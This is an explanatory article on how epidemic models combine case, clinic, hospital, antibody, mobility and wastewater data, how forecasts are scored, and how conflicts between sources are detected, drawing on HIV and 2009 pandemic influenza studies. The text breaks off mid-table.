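# Combining surveillance, mobility and clinical data in epidemic models, and what it does to forecast accuracy

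## What the data sources measure and how forecasts are scored

An epidemic model uses equations or a computer simulation to describe how an infection spreads through a population. Health agencies use these models to estimate how many people are infected now, how severe the disease is, and how many patients hospitals should expect over the coming weeks. Agencies can't count infections directly on that scale, so they work from partial records such as positive tests, visits to doctors, hospital admissions, antibodies in blood samples and, more recently, phone locations, web searches and the amount of virus in sewage. Since the 2009 influenza pandemic, modellers have increasingly combined several of these sources in one model, and the supply of data has grown quickly. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes COVIDcast, a public database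 that offered more than 170 signals for the United States from 12 sources. Researchers still have to measure whether the extra sources improve forecasts.

### Triangulation with and without a model

Triangulation means using several sources with different weaknesses to answer one question about an epidemic. Clinic records miss people who stay at home, and sewage samples miss people whose houses have septic tanks. If both show a rise, neither gap is likely to explain it.

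Rutherford, McFarland and colleagues (2010), in *Public health triangulation*, set out a qualitative form of the practice for HIV. Their twelve-step procedure begins with a question that officials could act on (in Malawi, local stakeholders proposed 33 and kept two) and ends with plans for public health action. In between, analysts gather existing surveys, clinic data, programme reports and expert opinion, judge the quality of each, and look for a hypothesis that accounts for all of them, including results that do not fit at first.

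In Uganda, HIV prevalence among women at antenatal clinics fell from 21.1% in 1991 to 9.8% in 1998 and 6.4% in 2001. Prevalence can fall because fewer people become infected or because infected people die, and clinic data alone cannot separate the two. The epidemiologists Rand Stoneburner and Daniel Low-Beer found similar declines in army recruits and blood donors, and a fall in new infections in cohort studies. Before prevalence fell, Ugandans had also begun to delay first sex and have fewer partners, whereas neighbouring countries at a similar stage of the epidemic showed neither change. Changes in behaviour therefore explain the decline better than deaths do.

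That is a good argument, but it includes no estimate of how much of the decline came from deaths. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The behavioural and infection data often come from different people, so a link between two national trends may not hold for individuals. Analysts who search many datasets without a fixed hypothesis will find some patterns by chance, and a second team may reach a different answer.

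Evidence synthesis combines several data sources in one statistical model, where they all inform shared unknown quantities. *Analysing Multiple Epidemic Data Sources* (De Angelis and Presanis, 2018) uses the severity of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England as an illustration. No single dataset gave the risk of hospital admission or death per infection, but antibody surveys, doctors' consultations, hospital admissions and death records together gave an estimate with a stated uncertainty. However, the analyst must specify how infections give rise to the records in each source, and a mistake in that specification carries through to the estimate.

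### What each source records

Case reports count infections that someone tested for, confirmed and reported. A source's ascertainment is the share of infections it records. For case counts, this share rises and falls with the supply of tests and people's willingness to take them. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021), who led the group behind COVIDcast, note in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* that some US health departments counted only laboratory-confirmed cases while others added suspected ones, and that departments might date a case by symptom onset, test or report. Reports usually come days after the test. When a department clears a backlog, weeks-old cases can appear as a spike on a single day.

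Clinic visit data measure symptoms, whatever their cause. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly counts of patients with influenza-like illness through a network of clinics called ILINet. In week 40 of 2025, these patients made 41,525 of 2,671,960 visits, or 1.6%, according to CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-like-Illness Reported by ILINet*. The share was 2.5% in week 47 and 3.1% in week 48, which contained Thanksgiving. Most of that last increase came from a 14% drop in total visits, probably because people put off routine appointments over the holiday. The number of ill patients rose only 6%. The counts also include colds and other infections, and official advice or news coverage can change who sees a doctor. Weekly figures arrive quickly, but they are preliminary and may change, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*.

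Insurance claims cover similar visits in more detail but arrive later. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report that signals built from claims kept changing for up to 60 days after the visit. Commercial claims also leave out prisoners and people who use the veterans' health system, among other groups.

Hospital records cover severe illness, so they lag infection by the time it takes to become seriously ill, plus reporting time. They depend less on testing habits than case counts do, but "hospitalizations" may mean new admissions or occupied beds, and may include patients who came in for something else and tested positive. Most reports also list patients under the hospital's county rather than their own. Hospitals in Pittsburgh's county, for example, serve a region of more than 4 million people, while the county itself has 1.2 million residents.

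Antibody surveys measure the share of people whose blood shows a past infection. They come closest to a count of all infections, including mild ones, but antibodies take weeks to develop and surveys are infrequent. The English surveys of 2009 used blood left over from tests for unrelated conditions, and the patients tested may differ from the general public. De Angelis and Presanis explain that from the second wave onward, the samples could not be used to distinguish infection from vaccination.

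Mobility data and web searches record behaviour. Mobility data from phone apps measure things such as time away from home or visits to bars, and are usually available within days. They cover only people who carry a phone with the right apps, and they show little about whether a traveller wore a mask or met anyone. People can search for a symptom such as loss of smell before they see a doctor, but healthy people also search when an illness is in the news. Search data can also be missing for many places, as in COVIDcast, where Google's COVID-19 symptom data covered fewer than a fifth of US counties.

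Wastewater carries virus from infected people on a sewer line, whether or not they have symptoms or can get a test. CDC's *About Wastewater Data* reports that results take about five to seven days from the toilet flush. Rain dilutes the samples, and virus decays in the pipes. Infected people also shed virus for some time, so a reading mixes new infections with older ones. Most samples come from municipal sewers, which don't serve roughly a fifth of US households.

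### The basic epidemic models

A model connects these records to the infections behind them. The standard starting point divides a population of size $N$ into susceptible ($S$), exposed but not yet infectious ($E$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$) people, hence the name SEIR:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\frac{\beta S I}{N},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\frac{\beta S I}{N}-\sigma E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

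Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible, $1/\sigma$ is the average time from infection to becoming infectious, and $1/\gamma$ is the average infectious period. The basic reproduction number, $R_0=\beta/\gamma$, is the average number of people one case infects at the start of an epidemic.

Early case counts mainly measure how fast an epidemic grows, and the same growth rate can correspond to different values of $R_0$. Suppose infections double every 6.6 days. If people are infected but not yet infectious for three days, then infectious for five, $R_0$ is 2.0. If the two periods are two days and three days, it is 1.6. Studies that follow individual patients can be used to estimate these periods. Case counts alone also can't establish what share of infections is reported. For example, 100 reported cases could be a tenth of 1,000 infections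 or a twentieth of 2,000, and an antibody survey helps to determine which. Resolving these ambiguities is the best reason for combining sources, but the benefit is primarily to estimation. A model with the wrong $R_0$ can still forecast next week's cases well if it has the right growth rate.

Three other types of model are common in this field. A renewal model sets new infections equal to the reproduction number times a weighted sum of recent infections. A metapopulation model represents a separate epidemic in each of several places and links the places by travel. An agent-based model simulates individual people and their contacts, which allows more detail but takes much more computation.

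### Four ways for a source to enter a model

In a full evidence synthesis, each source contributes a likelihood term. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown quantities and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for datasets that are independent once $\theta$ is known, then

$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid\theta)$$

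where $p(\theta)$ expresses what the analyst believed beforehand. Each dataset pulls the estimate toward the values that would make it probable, and precise datasets pull harder.

A data source can also enter a model as a fixed input. In a metapopulation model, a matrix of trips between cities might determine how often people from one city meet infectious people in another. If the matrix comes from phone data that undercount commuters, fitting the model does not correct the undercount, and the forecast's stated uncertainty does not include that error.

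Forecasters who use regression add the source as a predictor:

$$y_{t+h}=a+\sum_k b_k\,y_{t-k}+\sum_k c_k\,x_{t-k}+\text{error}$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to forecast, $x$ is the extra source, and $h$ is the forecast horizon, the time between the latest data and the date being forecast. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) used this kind of regression in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*. It doesn't require a model of how infections lead to searches or claims, but it assumes a stable relation between $x$ and $y$, and a new variant or a change in testing can break that relation.

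The last route is data assimilation, which repeatedly corrects a running simulation as new observations arrive. In the simplest case the correction is

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_{\text{pred}}+K\,(y-x_{\text{pred}}),\qquad K=\frac{s_{\text{pred}}^2}{s_{\text{pred}}^2+s_{\text{obs}}^2}$$

where the $s$ terms are the standard deviations of the prediction and the observation. An uncertain prediction moves a long way toward the data, and a confident one hardly moves. Forecasters of US influenza use a version that runs many simulations side by side.

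### When two sources disagree

Suppose one source implies 1,000 infections a week and another implies 1,400, each with a standard deviation of 100. The usual way to combine them, inverse-variance pooling, weights each estimate by one over its squared standard deviation:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{1000/100^2+1400/100^2}{1/100^2+1/100^2}=1200,\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/100^2+1/100^2}}\approx 71$$

Two likelihood terms with normal errors give a pooled estimate of 1,200, and so does one step of data assimilation with 1,000 as the prediction and 1,400 as the observation. If the first source is right, the pooled estimate is 200 too high, and its 95% interval, about 1,061 to 1,339, is too narrow to include the true value of 1,000. The analyst would have done better with the first source alone.

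The standard deviation would also have been 71 if both sources had given 1,200, because the formula does not account for disagreement between them. If both sources were unbiased, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 141, and a gap of 400 or more would occur about once in 200 times. Such a gap is called a conflict, which means that two sources imply values of the same quantity that differ by more than their stated uncertainty allows. Statisticians have formal tests for conflict, including a recent one in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025).

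*Four key challenges in infectious disease modelling using data from multiple sources* (De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues, 2015) lists how to weight evidence of unequal quality as its first challenge. Dropping the weaker source loses information and may introduce bias. Analysts can instead allow a source more random variation, reduce the influence of its likelihood term, or add a parameter for its bias. In the example, an analyst who believes that the second source runs about 300 too high, give or take 200, gets a combined estimate of 1,017. An analyst who believes that the first source runs 300 too low, with the same margin, gets 1,383. Neither can tell from the two numbers alone who is right. De Angelis and colleagues offer no general rule for weighting and say that results are rarely robust to the choice.

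The second challenge is dependence between datasets. During the 2009 pandemic, people in England with flu symptoms could see a general practitioner, contact the National Pandemic Flu Service by phone or internet, or do both. No data showed how many did both. The few studies that used the two sources treated them as independent, although the service was meant to draw patients away from practices. Treating overlapping records as separate evidence overstates precision. In the pooling example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would raise the standard deviation from 71 to 87.

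The third challenge is computation. The usual fitting method runs the model many times, so a detailed model with several datasets may take too long to be useful during an outbreak. The fourth, which De Angelis and colleagues call model criticism, is to check whether the data sources conflict, whether the data can determine the unknowns at all, and how much each source influences the result. In one set of English pandemic studies, modellers found informally that they needed at least three of four kinds of information to estimate both the timing and the size of the epidemic.

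### Scoring a forecast

Good forecasts come with ranges, so a score has to judge the range as well as the central value. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommended the measures that most of the field now uses. Take a forecast $F$ with a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Its interval score is

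$$IS_\alpha(F,y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term charges for width and the others charge for a miss. For a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30, the score is 20 for width plus $4\times10$ for the miss, or 60. (Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* and call the 40 points a penalty for underprediction. The forecast was too high, so the penalty is for overprediction.)

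The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

$$WIS(F,y)=\frac{1}{K+1/2}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}(F,y)\right)$$

Lower is better, and the units are those of the data. Take two forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, each with a median of 50 and two intervals:

| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 50 occur | WIS if 30 occur |
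|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40–60 | 25–80 | 3.1 | 11.1 |
| Narrow | 47–53 | 42–58 | 0.9 | 16.5 |

For the wide forecast and an outcome of 30, the sum is $(10+0.25\times60+0.05\times55)/2.5=11.1$. The narrow forecast scores better than the wide one when it is right, but worse when it is wrong. WIS is proper, meaning that a team gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Forecasting hubs, which collect predictions from many teams, usually ask for eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of wastewater forecasts, calls WIS the field's de facto standard.

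WIS and the older logarithmic score can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other with a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The second does better on WIS, at 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its range lay closer to the outcome. A hospital manager might well favor the WIS ranking, but a planner for whom one badly missed surge would be a disaster might want the logarithmic score, which penalizes such misses more heavily.

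Raw WIS also grows with the size of the outbreak, so a team that forecasts only quiet weeks will look good. Relative WIS deals with this by comparing models in pairs on the targets they share. Evaluators take the ratio of each pair's average scores, then take the geometric mean of all the ratios involving a given model and scale it so that a simple baseline equals 1. In the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the baseline repeated the latest week's deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes. Cramer and colleagues found that the hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts, scored 0.61 over 79 weeks, or 39% less error than the baseline. Ten of the 28 models evaluated, including the baseline itself, scored 1 or higher.

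Coverage, a separate check, compares how often the true value falls inside the forecast range with how often it should. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes, while one team's contained 31%. Average coverage can be much higher than coverage in the weeks that matter most. In CDC's FluSight influenza forecasting project, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead covered about 86% of outcomes over the 2022–23 season. In the worst week, during the sharp autumn rise, they covered 29% (*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 2024). High coverage alone doesn't show that forecasts are good, since a team can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful.

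### Measuring what one source adds

Of the seven individual models with the lowest relative WIS in the COVID-19 hub, four used data beyond cases, hospitalizations and deaths. This shows only that extra data did not guarantee accuracy and that a team could do well without them. The models also differed in their equations, assumptions and staff, and Cramer and colleagues conclude that hub forecasts cannot isolate the effect of any one factor.

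The cleaner test is an ablation, which runs the same model with and without one source and keeps everything else fixed, including the training period, the tuning procedure, and the dates and places scored. Nicholas Reich and colleagues did this for hospital forecasts in California and Massachusetts in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (2023). An earlier study had found that a model with case counts beat its rivals, but the rivals also differed in other ways. When Reich and colleagues changed only the case data, they found no model in which recent cases consistently improved the forecast.

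An ablation can still mislead if it uses the wrong data vintage, meaning the version of a dataset that was available on a given date, before later revisions. COVIDcast stores two dates for every value, the day the events happened and the day the database issued the figure, so a researcher can reconstruct what a forecaster would have seen. For many of the COVID-19 signals based on insurance claims, Rosenfeld and Tibshirani report a median gap of more than 10% between first and final values, and the figures took about 30 days to settle within 5%. A test on final data gives the model information that nobody had at the time. It also favours heavily revised sources over stable ones, which can reverse a comparison between them.

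Leading indicators are signals that tend to rise or fall before the quantity of interest. In *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*, Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) of the UK Health Security Agency distinguish between indicators that are associated with that quantity in past data, those that improve forecasts, and those that still improve forecasts under real data delays. An indicator that runs two weeks ahead of admissions but takes a week to arrive gives one week's warning. Smoothing can also create a false advantage, because a centred average for Monday already contains Tuesday's figure. Some leads are just arithmetic, such as new admissions peaking before occupied beds because patients stay for several days.

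Many agencies overwrite old figures, so the earlier versions needed for a fair test may no longer exist. Researchers can approximate them by deleting the most recent days from each series, which reproduces the delay but none of the later corrections. Researchers can also model the corrections. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (2025) presents a method that predicts the final value of a preliminary figure, with a range, from past revisions and recent disease activity. This method also needs an archive of old versions for training.

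## Finding conflicts between sources: HIV and pandemic influenza in England

Statisticians at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge and their collaborators have used evidence synthesis to estimate how many people in England were living with HIV and how many caught influenza in the 2009 pandemic. The United Kingdom has used their approach as its official method for estimating HIV prevalence since 2005, according to *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues, 2014). The same group developed ways to check whether the sources in such a model conflict. These checks test consistency rather than forecast accuracy, and there is no true count of infections to score the estimates against.

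### How node-splitting works

Two estimates of the same number are easy to compare, as in the pooling example. In a full evidence synthesis, though, most sources measure different things, and a conflict may appear only after several equations connect them. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) describes node-splitting, a general way to find such conflicts. The name comes from modellers' diagrams, in which each unknown quantity is a node.

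The analyst picks a quantity $\theta$ that two independent groups of evidence both inform, and makes two copies of it, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$. One group of data, $y_a$, informs only $\theta_a$, and the other, $y_b$, informs only $\theta_b$. Fitting the two halves separately gives each copy its own posterior distribution, which is the range of values that remain plausible after seeing the data, with a probability for each. The analyst then takes the difference

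$$\delta=h(\theta_a)-h(\theta_b)$$

where $h$ puts the quantity on a convenient scale, such as the logarithm for a count or the log-odds for a proportion. If the two groups of evidence are consistent, zero should be a plausible value of $\delta$. The conflict p-value measures how plausible it is:

$$c=2\times\min\{\Pr(\delta>0\mid y_a,y_b),\;1-\Pr(\delta>0\mid y_a,y_b)\}$$

Software draws thousands of values of each copy, and the analyst counts how often one exceeds the other. If $\theta_a$ is larger in only 1% of draws, $c$ is twice that, or 0.02. A small value means conflict, so $c$ measures consistency, and Presanis and colleagues concede that the name may be a misnomer. When the analyst already suspects that one source gives estimates that are too low, a one-sided version without the doubling makes more sense.

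Splitting a model in two can leave one copy of the shared parameter without a prior distribution. The usual replacement is a Jeffreys prior, which is weak enough that the data largely determine the estimate. For a proportion, it carries about as much information as one extra observation. The formula for $c$ also assumes that $\delta$ has a single, roughly symmetric peak, which causes problems in some of the influenza models.

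### Twelve sources on HIV in antenatal clinics

The 2013 paper's main HIV example uses data that Ades and Cliffe had assembled in 2002 to help decide whether antenatal clinics should screen every woman for HIV or only those at high risk. Their model divides the women into those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who inject drugs, and everyone else. For each group it estimates the group's size, the share with HIV, and the share of infected women who already have a diagnosis. Twelve sources inform these unknowns:

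| Source | What it measured | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Women born in sub-Saharan Africa | 11,044 of 104,577 | 10.6% |
| 2 | Women who injected drugs in the last five years | 12 of 882 | 1.4% |
| 3 | HIV in women born in sub-Saharan Africa | 252 of 15,428 | 1.6% |
| 4 | HIV in women who inject drugs | 10 of 473 | 2.1% |
| 5 | HIV in women born elsewhere | 74 of 136,139 | 0.05% |
| 6 | HIV in all pregnant women | 254 of 102,287 | 0.25% |
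| 7 | Diagnosed women who were born in sub-Saharan Africa | 43 of 60 | 72% |
| 8 | Diagnosed women born elsewhere who inject drugs | 4 of 17 | 24% |
| 9 | Infected women with a diagnosis | 87 of 254 | 34% |
| 10 | Infected women who inject drugs with a diagnosis | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| 11 | Serotype B in infected women born in sub-Saharan Africa | 14 of 118 | 12% |
| 12 | Serotype B in infected women born elsewhere | 5 of 31 | 16% |

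Sources 2 and 4 measure the injecting group directly. If 12 of 882 women inject drugs, and 10 of 473 women who inject drugs have HIV, then about 29 in every 100,000 women both inject drugs and have HIV.

Sources 6 to 10 together give an indirect estimate of the same quantity. Source 6 gives 248 infected women per 100,000, and source 9 implies that 85 of them have a diagnosis. Of every 60 diagnosed women, 17 were born outside sub-Saharan Africa, and 4 of those 17 inject drugs, which gives 5.7 diagnosed women in this group per 100,000. Since 80% of infected women in the group have a diagnosis, the total including undiagnosed women is about 7 per 100,000, a quarter of the direct figure.

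The counts are small, so some gap could arise by chance. A rough normal approximation on the log scale puts the difference between 29 and 7 at 2.1 standard deviations, which gives a conflict p-value of about 0.035. The serotype data also suggest a conflict. Serotype B is a type of HIV, and the model assumes that every infected woman who injects drugs has it. If the figure of 29 were right, these women would make up more than half of all infected women born outside sub-Saharan Africa, and about 20 of the 31 women in source 12 should have had serotype B, but only five did.

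Presanis and colleagues ran the full comparison in two ways. They first split the model at each of the six quantities with direct data. They then left out each of the 12 sources in turn and compared it with what the other 11 implied. In both analyses, sources 2 and 4 conflicted with the rest of the model.

The analysis did not establish what was wrong with these sources, and the test could not have shown which one to doubt. The other ten sources constrain almost nothing about the injecting group except the number of infected women in it, which is the group's size multiplied by its HIV prevalence. If source 4 is right, a total of 7 per 100,000 implies about 3 injectors among the 882 women in source 2. If source 2 is right, the same total implies two or three infections among the 473 women in source 4. Either correction would remove the conflict, as would smaller corrections to both.

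### Influenza severity in 2009

During a pandemic, officials need to know how likely an infection is to put someone in hospital or kill them. Dividing deaths by confirmed cases gives a biased answer, because severe cases are much more likely to get a test. Presanis, Pebody and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesising Evidence to Estimate Pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 Influenza Severity in 2009–2011*, instead modelled the whole sequence from infection to death:

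$$\text{population}\to\text{infected}\to\text{symptomatic}\to\text{in hospital}\to\begin{cases}\text{intensive care}\\\text{death}\end{cases}$$

Each arrow stands for a probability that varies by age. The number of people with symptoms, for example, is the number infected times the probability of symptoms given infection. The risk of death per infection is then a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(D\mid \text{Inf})=\Pr(S\mid \text{Inf})\times\Pr(H\mid S)\times\Pr(D\mid H)$$

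Here Inf, $S$, $H$ and $D$ stand for infection, symptoms, hospital admission and death. The model assumes that everyone who died of influenza died in hospital, though not necessarily in intensive care.

Surveillance systems miss people at every level. If $N_l$ people truly reached level $l$, the model treats the recorded number $O_l$ as

$$O_l\sim\text{Binomial}(N_l,\,d_l)$$

where the detection probability $d_l$ is the source's ascertainment. As with case reports, the records from one level cannot determine both $N_l$ and $d_l$, so the model also needs other sources or prior information.

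The model used two sources to estimate the number of people with symptoms in the first wave, in the summer of 2009. The Health Protection Agency, then the national public health body, produced estimates from doctors' consultations and swab tests, adjusted for the share of ill people who see a doctor. Antibody surveys gave the number of infections, which the model converted to symptomatic cases using a prior estimate of the share of infections that cause symptoms.

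In their 2013 paper, Presanis and colleagues tested whether these agreed by splitting the model at the number of symptomatic people. One part contained the antibody data and the prior on symptoms, and the other contained the agency's estimates, taken at face value, and the hospital, intensive care and death data. They used a one-sided test because officials already thought the agency's estimates were too low.

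They found conflict in children. The two distributions were visibly apart for babies under one, and the p-values in the child age groups were below 0.1. That threshold is lenient, but the direction of the conflict matched what officials already suspected. They detected no conflict in adults, because the surveys had tested few adults and the resulting estimates were too uncertain to show one. The combined estimates stayed close to those from the half with the agency's figures and the severe cases, so the antibody surveys provided little check on the official numbers for adults.

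A more routine check, which looks for data points that a fitted model reproduces badly, had missed the problem because the fit looked acceptable. The model could match both the many infections and the few symptomatic cases because it estimated an implausibly low share of infections with symptoms. A good fit to all the data can therefore hide a conflict between datasets if the estimate of a less certain quantity can shift to fit both.

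### The census and the survey

In another HIV study, the cause of a conflict did become clear. *Conflicting evidence in a Bayesian synthesis of surveillance data* (2008) estimated HIV prevalence among people aged 15 to 44 in England and Wales by dividing the population into exposure groups and estimating each group's size, HIV prevalence and proportion diagnosed. Census and survey data gave conflicting values for the number of women born in sub-Saharan Africa.

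A survey of infection can affect the estimated size of a group because overall prevalence is a weighted average, as De Angelis (2011), in *Epidemic monitoring using synthesis of information from multiple sources*, sets out:

$$\pi_{\text{all}}=\rho\,\pi_{\text{SSA}}+(1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{other}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of women born in sub-Saharan Africa and each $\pi$ is an HIV prevalence. The three prevalences determine $\rho$. In the antenatal data above, sources 3, 5 and 6 imply that 12.3% of women were born in sub-Saharan Africa, while source 1 recorded 10.6%. With more precise data, a gap like this could become a conflict, even though none of the three prevalence surveys was designed to measure where women were born.

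The modellers found the census conflict through the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits each data item. An item that fits well contributes about 1 on average, so a larger contribution suggests a possible conflict. They traced this one to a naive assumption that the survey was representative. A group can make up a larger share of a survey than of the population, for example if more of its members live where the survey recruits. This was a specific reason to doubt how the model used the survey, although the census was not necessarily right about everything. They resolved the conflict in two ways, by excluding data and by expanding the model to allow for the bias.

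### Remedies and what they assume

Dropping a source is the simplest remedy, but it assumes that the analyst knows which source is at fault and that the remaining data can still determine the answer. De Angelis reported that in a model of the 2009 pandemic in London, the other data could not outweigh the prior assumptions without antibody surveys. In that situation, removing a suspect source would end the conflict but leave the answer dependent mainly on the modellers' prior assumptions.

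A bias parameter keeps the source but allows it to be wrong in a particular way. For household surveys of drug use, which De Angelis used in a model of hepatitis C, the adjustment was

$$\text{logit}(\rho_{\text{survey}})=\text{logit}(\rho)+b$$

where $\rho$ is the true share of people who inject drugs, or used to, and logit means log-odds. If $b$ is negative, the survey runs low. The model can estimate $b$ only if other evidence, here including a separate study of current drug users in London, indicates where the truth lies. The analyst also has to decide whether all surveys share one bias or whether it differs by survey or by group:

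| Assumed bias in household surveys | Former injectors | Hepatitis C prevalence (95% interval) | DIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73% | 0.32% (0.27–0.39) | 1022 |
| Same for all surveys and groups | 2.69% | 0.82% (0.60–1.16) | 976 |
| Differs by risk group | 1.41% | 0.60% (0.39–0.97) | 978 |
| Differs by survey | 2.79% | 0.85% (0.60–1.21) | 981 |
| Differs by both | 1.45% | 0.61% (0.39–0.99) | 986 |

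DIC, the deviance information criterion, penalises both poor fit and complexity, and lower is better. The data clearly favour some bias over none, but they barely distinguish a common bias from one that differs between current and former injectors, and the estimated number of former injectors nearly doubles from one to the other. The bias parameter lets the model allow for bias in the surveys, but the estimate now depends heavily on an assumption that the data can hardly test.

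For influenza, the 2014 paper's main analysis allowed the Health Protection Agency's estimates to be too low by adding a detection probability, but it assumed that the antibody surveys from before and after the first wave were unbiased. If those surveys had overstated infection, the model would have attributed part of that error to the agency's estimates.

Down-weighting a source, for instance by allowing it more random variation, works well when its errors go in either direction. It helps less when the source is consistently too low. In the pooling example, doubling both standard deviations would widen the interval enough to include both sources' estimates, but the pooled estimate would stay at 1,200, which is wrong if either source is right.

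In a sensitivity analysis, Presanis and colleagues repeated their estimates while varying which antibody data they included and which sources they treated as biased. In the main analysis, the estimated share of the population infected was 11.2% (interval 7.4% to 18.9%). Adding blood samples from after the second wave raised it to 28.4% (26.0% to 30.8%). The estimated risk of death in the second wave fell from about 9 per 100,000 infections to 2.7.

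Those two intervals for infection do not overlap. The one based on more data is narrower, but it may be the worse estimate, because the later samples could include vaccinated people and people at unusually high risk of infection. A reader who saw only that estimate would have little reason to suspect a problem.

In every version, severity was highest in the youngest children and in older adults, and average severity appeared to rise over successive waves. Changing the prior assumptions about infection made little difference. A sensitivity analysis can show which conclusions depend on the disputed data, but it covers only the alternatives the analyst tried and doesn't identify which is correct. Outside data could help, but Presanis and colleagues note that modellers rarely have any left for validation because they have usually used it all in the synthesis.

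### Many tests and undetectable conflicts

There are many places to look for conflict in a large model. Even if the sources agreed, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Tests that share data are also correlated, which makes simple corrections inaccurate.

Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2017), in *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, adjust for both problems. They convert each difference to a z-score, its distance from zero in standard deviations, and compare it with the largest z-score expected among all the tests if no conflict existed. The calculation accounts for the correlations between tests. They also run a global test of whether conflict exists anywhere.

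For a model of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland, the global test gave a p-value of 0.001, strong evidence of a conflict somewhere. Before adjustment, the clearest conflicts concerned the number of diagnosed men (p = 0.039) and the upper bound on that number (p = 0.008). After adjustment, these p-values rose to 0.058 and 0.175, and no single location was significant at the usual 5% level. The adjustment assumes roughly normal distributions, which did not quite hold here, so the paper presents the adjusted values as exploratory.

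Part of this conflict came from priors that looked harmless. The model used flat priors, from 0 to 1, for the share of men in the group, the share of those men with HIV, and the share of infections that were diagnosed. In a population of 15.7 million, these priors together imply nearly 2 million diagnosed men on average, and the real number was far down in the lower tail of the implied distribution. Leaving out data items one or two at a time also revealed a conflict within the data, between direct evidence on the number of diagnosed men and the number implied by the group's size and its rate of diagnosed infection.

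Finding no conflict between sources is weak reassurance unless the test had a real chance of finding one. The tests could not have found a conflict involving the Polish data on undiagnosed infection, because no other source determined that quantity. They also found none involving the adult influenza data, because the antibody estimates were too imprecise to reveal one. Two sources can also agree closely and both be wrong if they miss the same people.

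The result also depends on where the analyst splits the evidence. In a comparison of 24 trials of stop-smoking programmes, Presanis and colleagues found a 94.7% posterior probability of no conflict under one split and 23.4% under another. A split can reveal a conflict only if the conflicting items are on opposite sides. They recommend testing throughout the model rather than relying on one global test. This takes a lot of computing, since every split needs a new model run, and it makes correcting for multiple tests more important.

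### Score-based checks

Node-splitting is also limited because each half of the model must produce a usable estimate on its own. This became difficult in the third wave of pandemic influenza, in the winter of 2010–11, when hospital surveillance had shrunk from 129 hospital trusts to a sample of 23 and the intensive care data distinguished only children from adults. When modellers split the severity model, some halves gave distributions with several peaks, which make the usual conflict p-value hard to interpret.

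*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, published by Fuming Yang, David Nott and Anne Presanis in November 2025, describes an alternative. The method measures how much the model would benefit from loosening the assumed link between one source, such as the intensive care data, and the rest of the model.

1. Fit the model without the intensive care data, and draw many plausible values of $N_H$, the number of people in hospital with influenza.
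2. For each value, fit the intensive care part of the model and draw a value of $N_I$, the number of those patients who entered intensive care.
3. Add a parameter $\tau$ to the link between the two numbers. With $\tau=1$, $N_I$ varies as the original binomial model assumes, and other values allow more or less variation.
4. Compute the score, which is the rate at which the log-probability of $N_I$ changes as $\tau$ moves away from 1:

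$$S_\tau=\left.\frac{d}{d\tau}\log p(N_I\mid N_H,\tau)\right|_{\tau=1}$$

5. Simulate values of $N_I$ from the original model and compute their scores. The share with a score at least as large as the one from the data is the p-value for that draw.
6. Combine the p-values from all the draws into one. Because the draws share the same data, their p-values are not independent, and the combination has to allow for that.

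Yang, Nott and Presanis combine p-values in two ways. One puts an upper bound on the probability of the observed pattern of p-values, and the other, the half-Cauchy combination, gives extra influence to very small p-values. In a simulation with five groups of data, they shifted one group away from the rest. With a large shift, the two combined p-values for that group were 0.004 and 0.003, and node-splitting gave 0.004. With a smaller shift, the combined p-values were 0.062 and 0.020, and node-splitting gave 0.057.

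For the third influenza wave they got these results, with the upper-bound value first and the half-Cauchy value second:

| Data under test | 0–4 | 5–14 | 15–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
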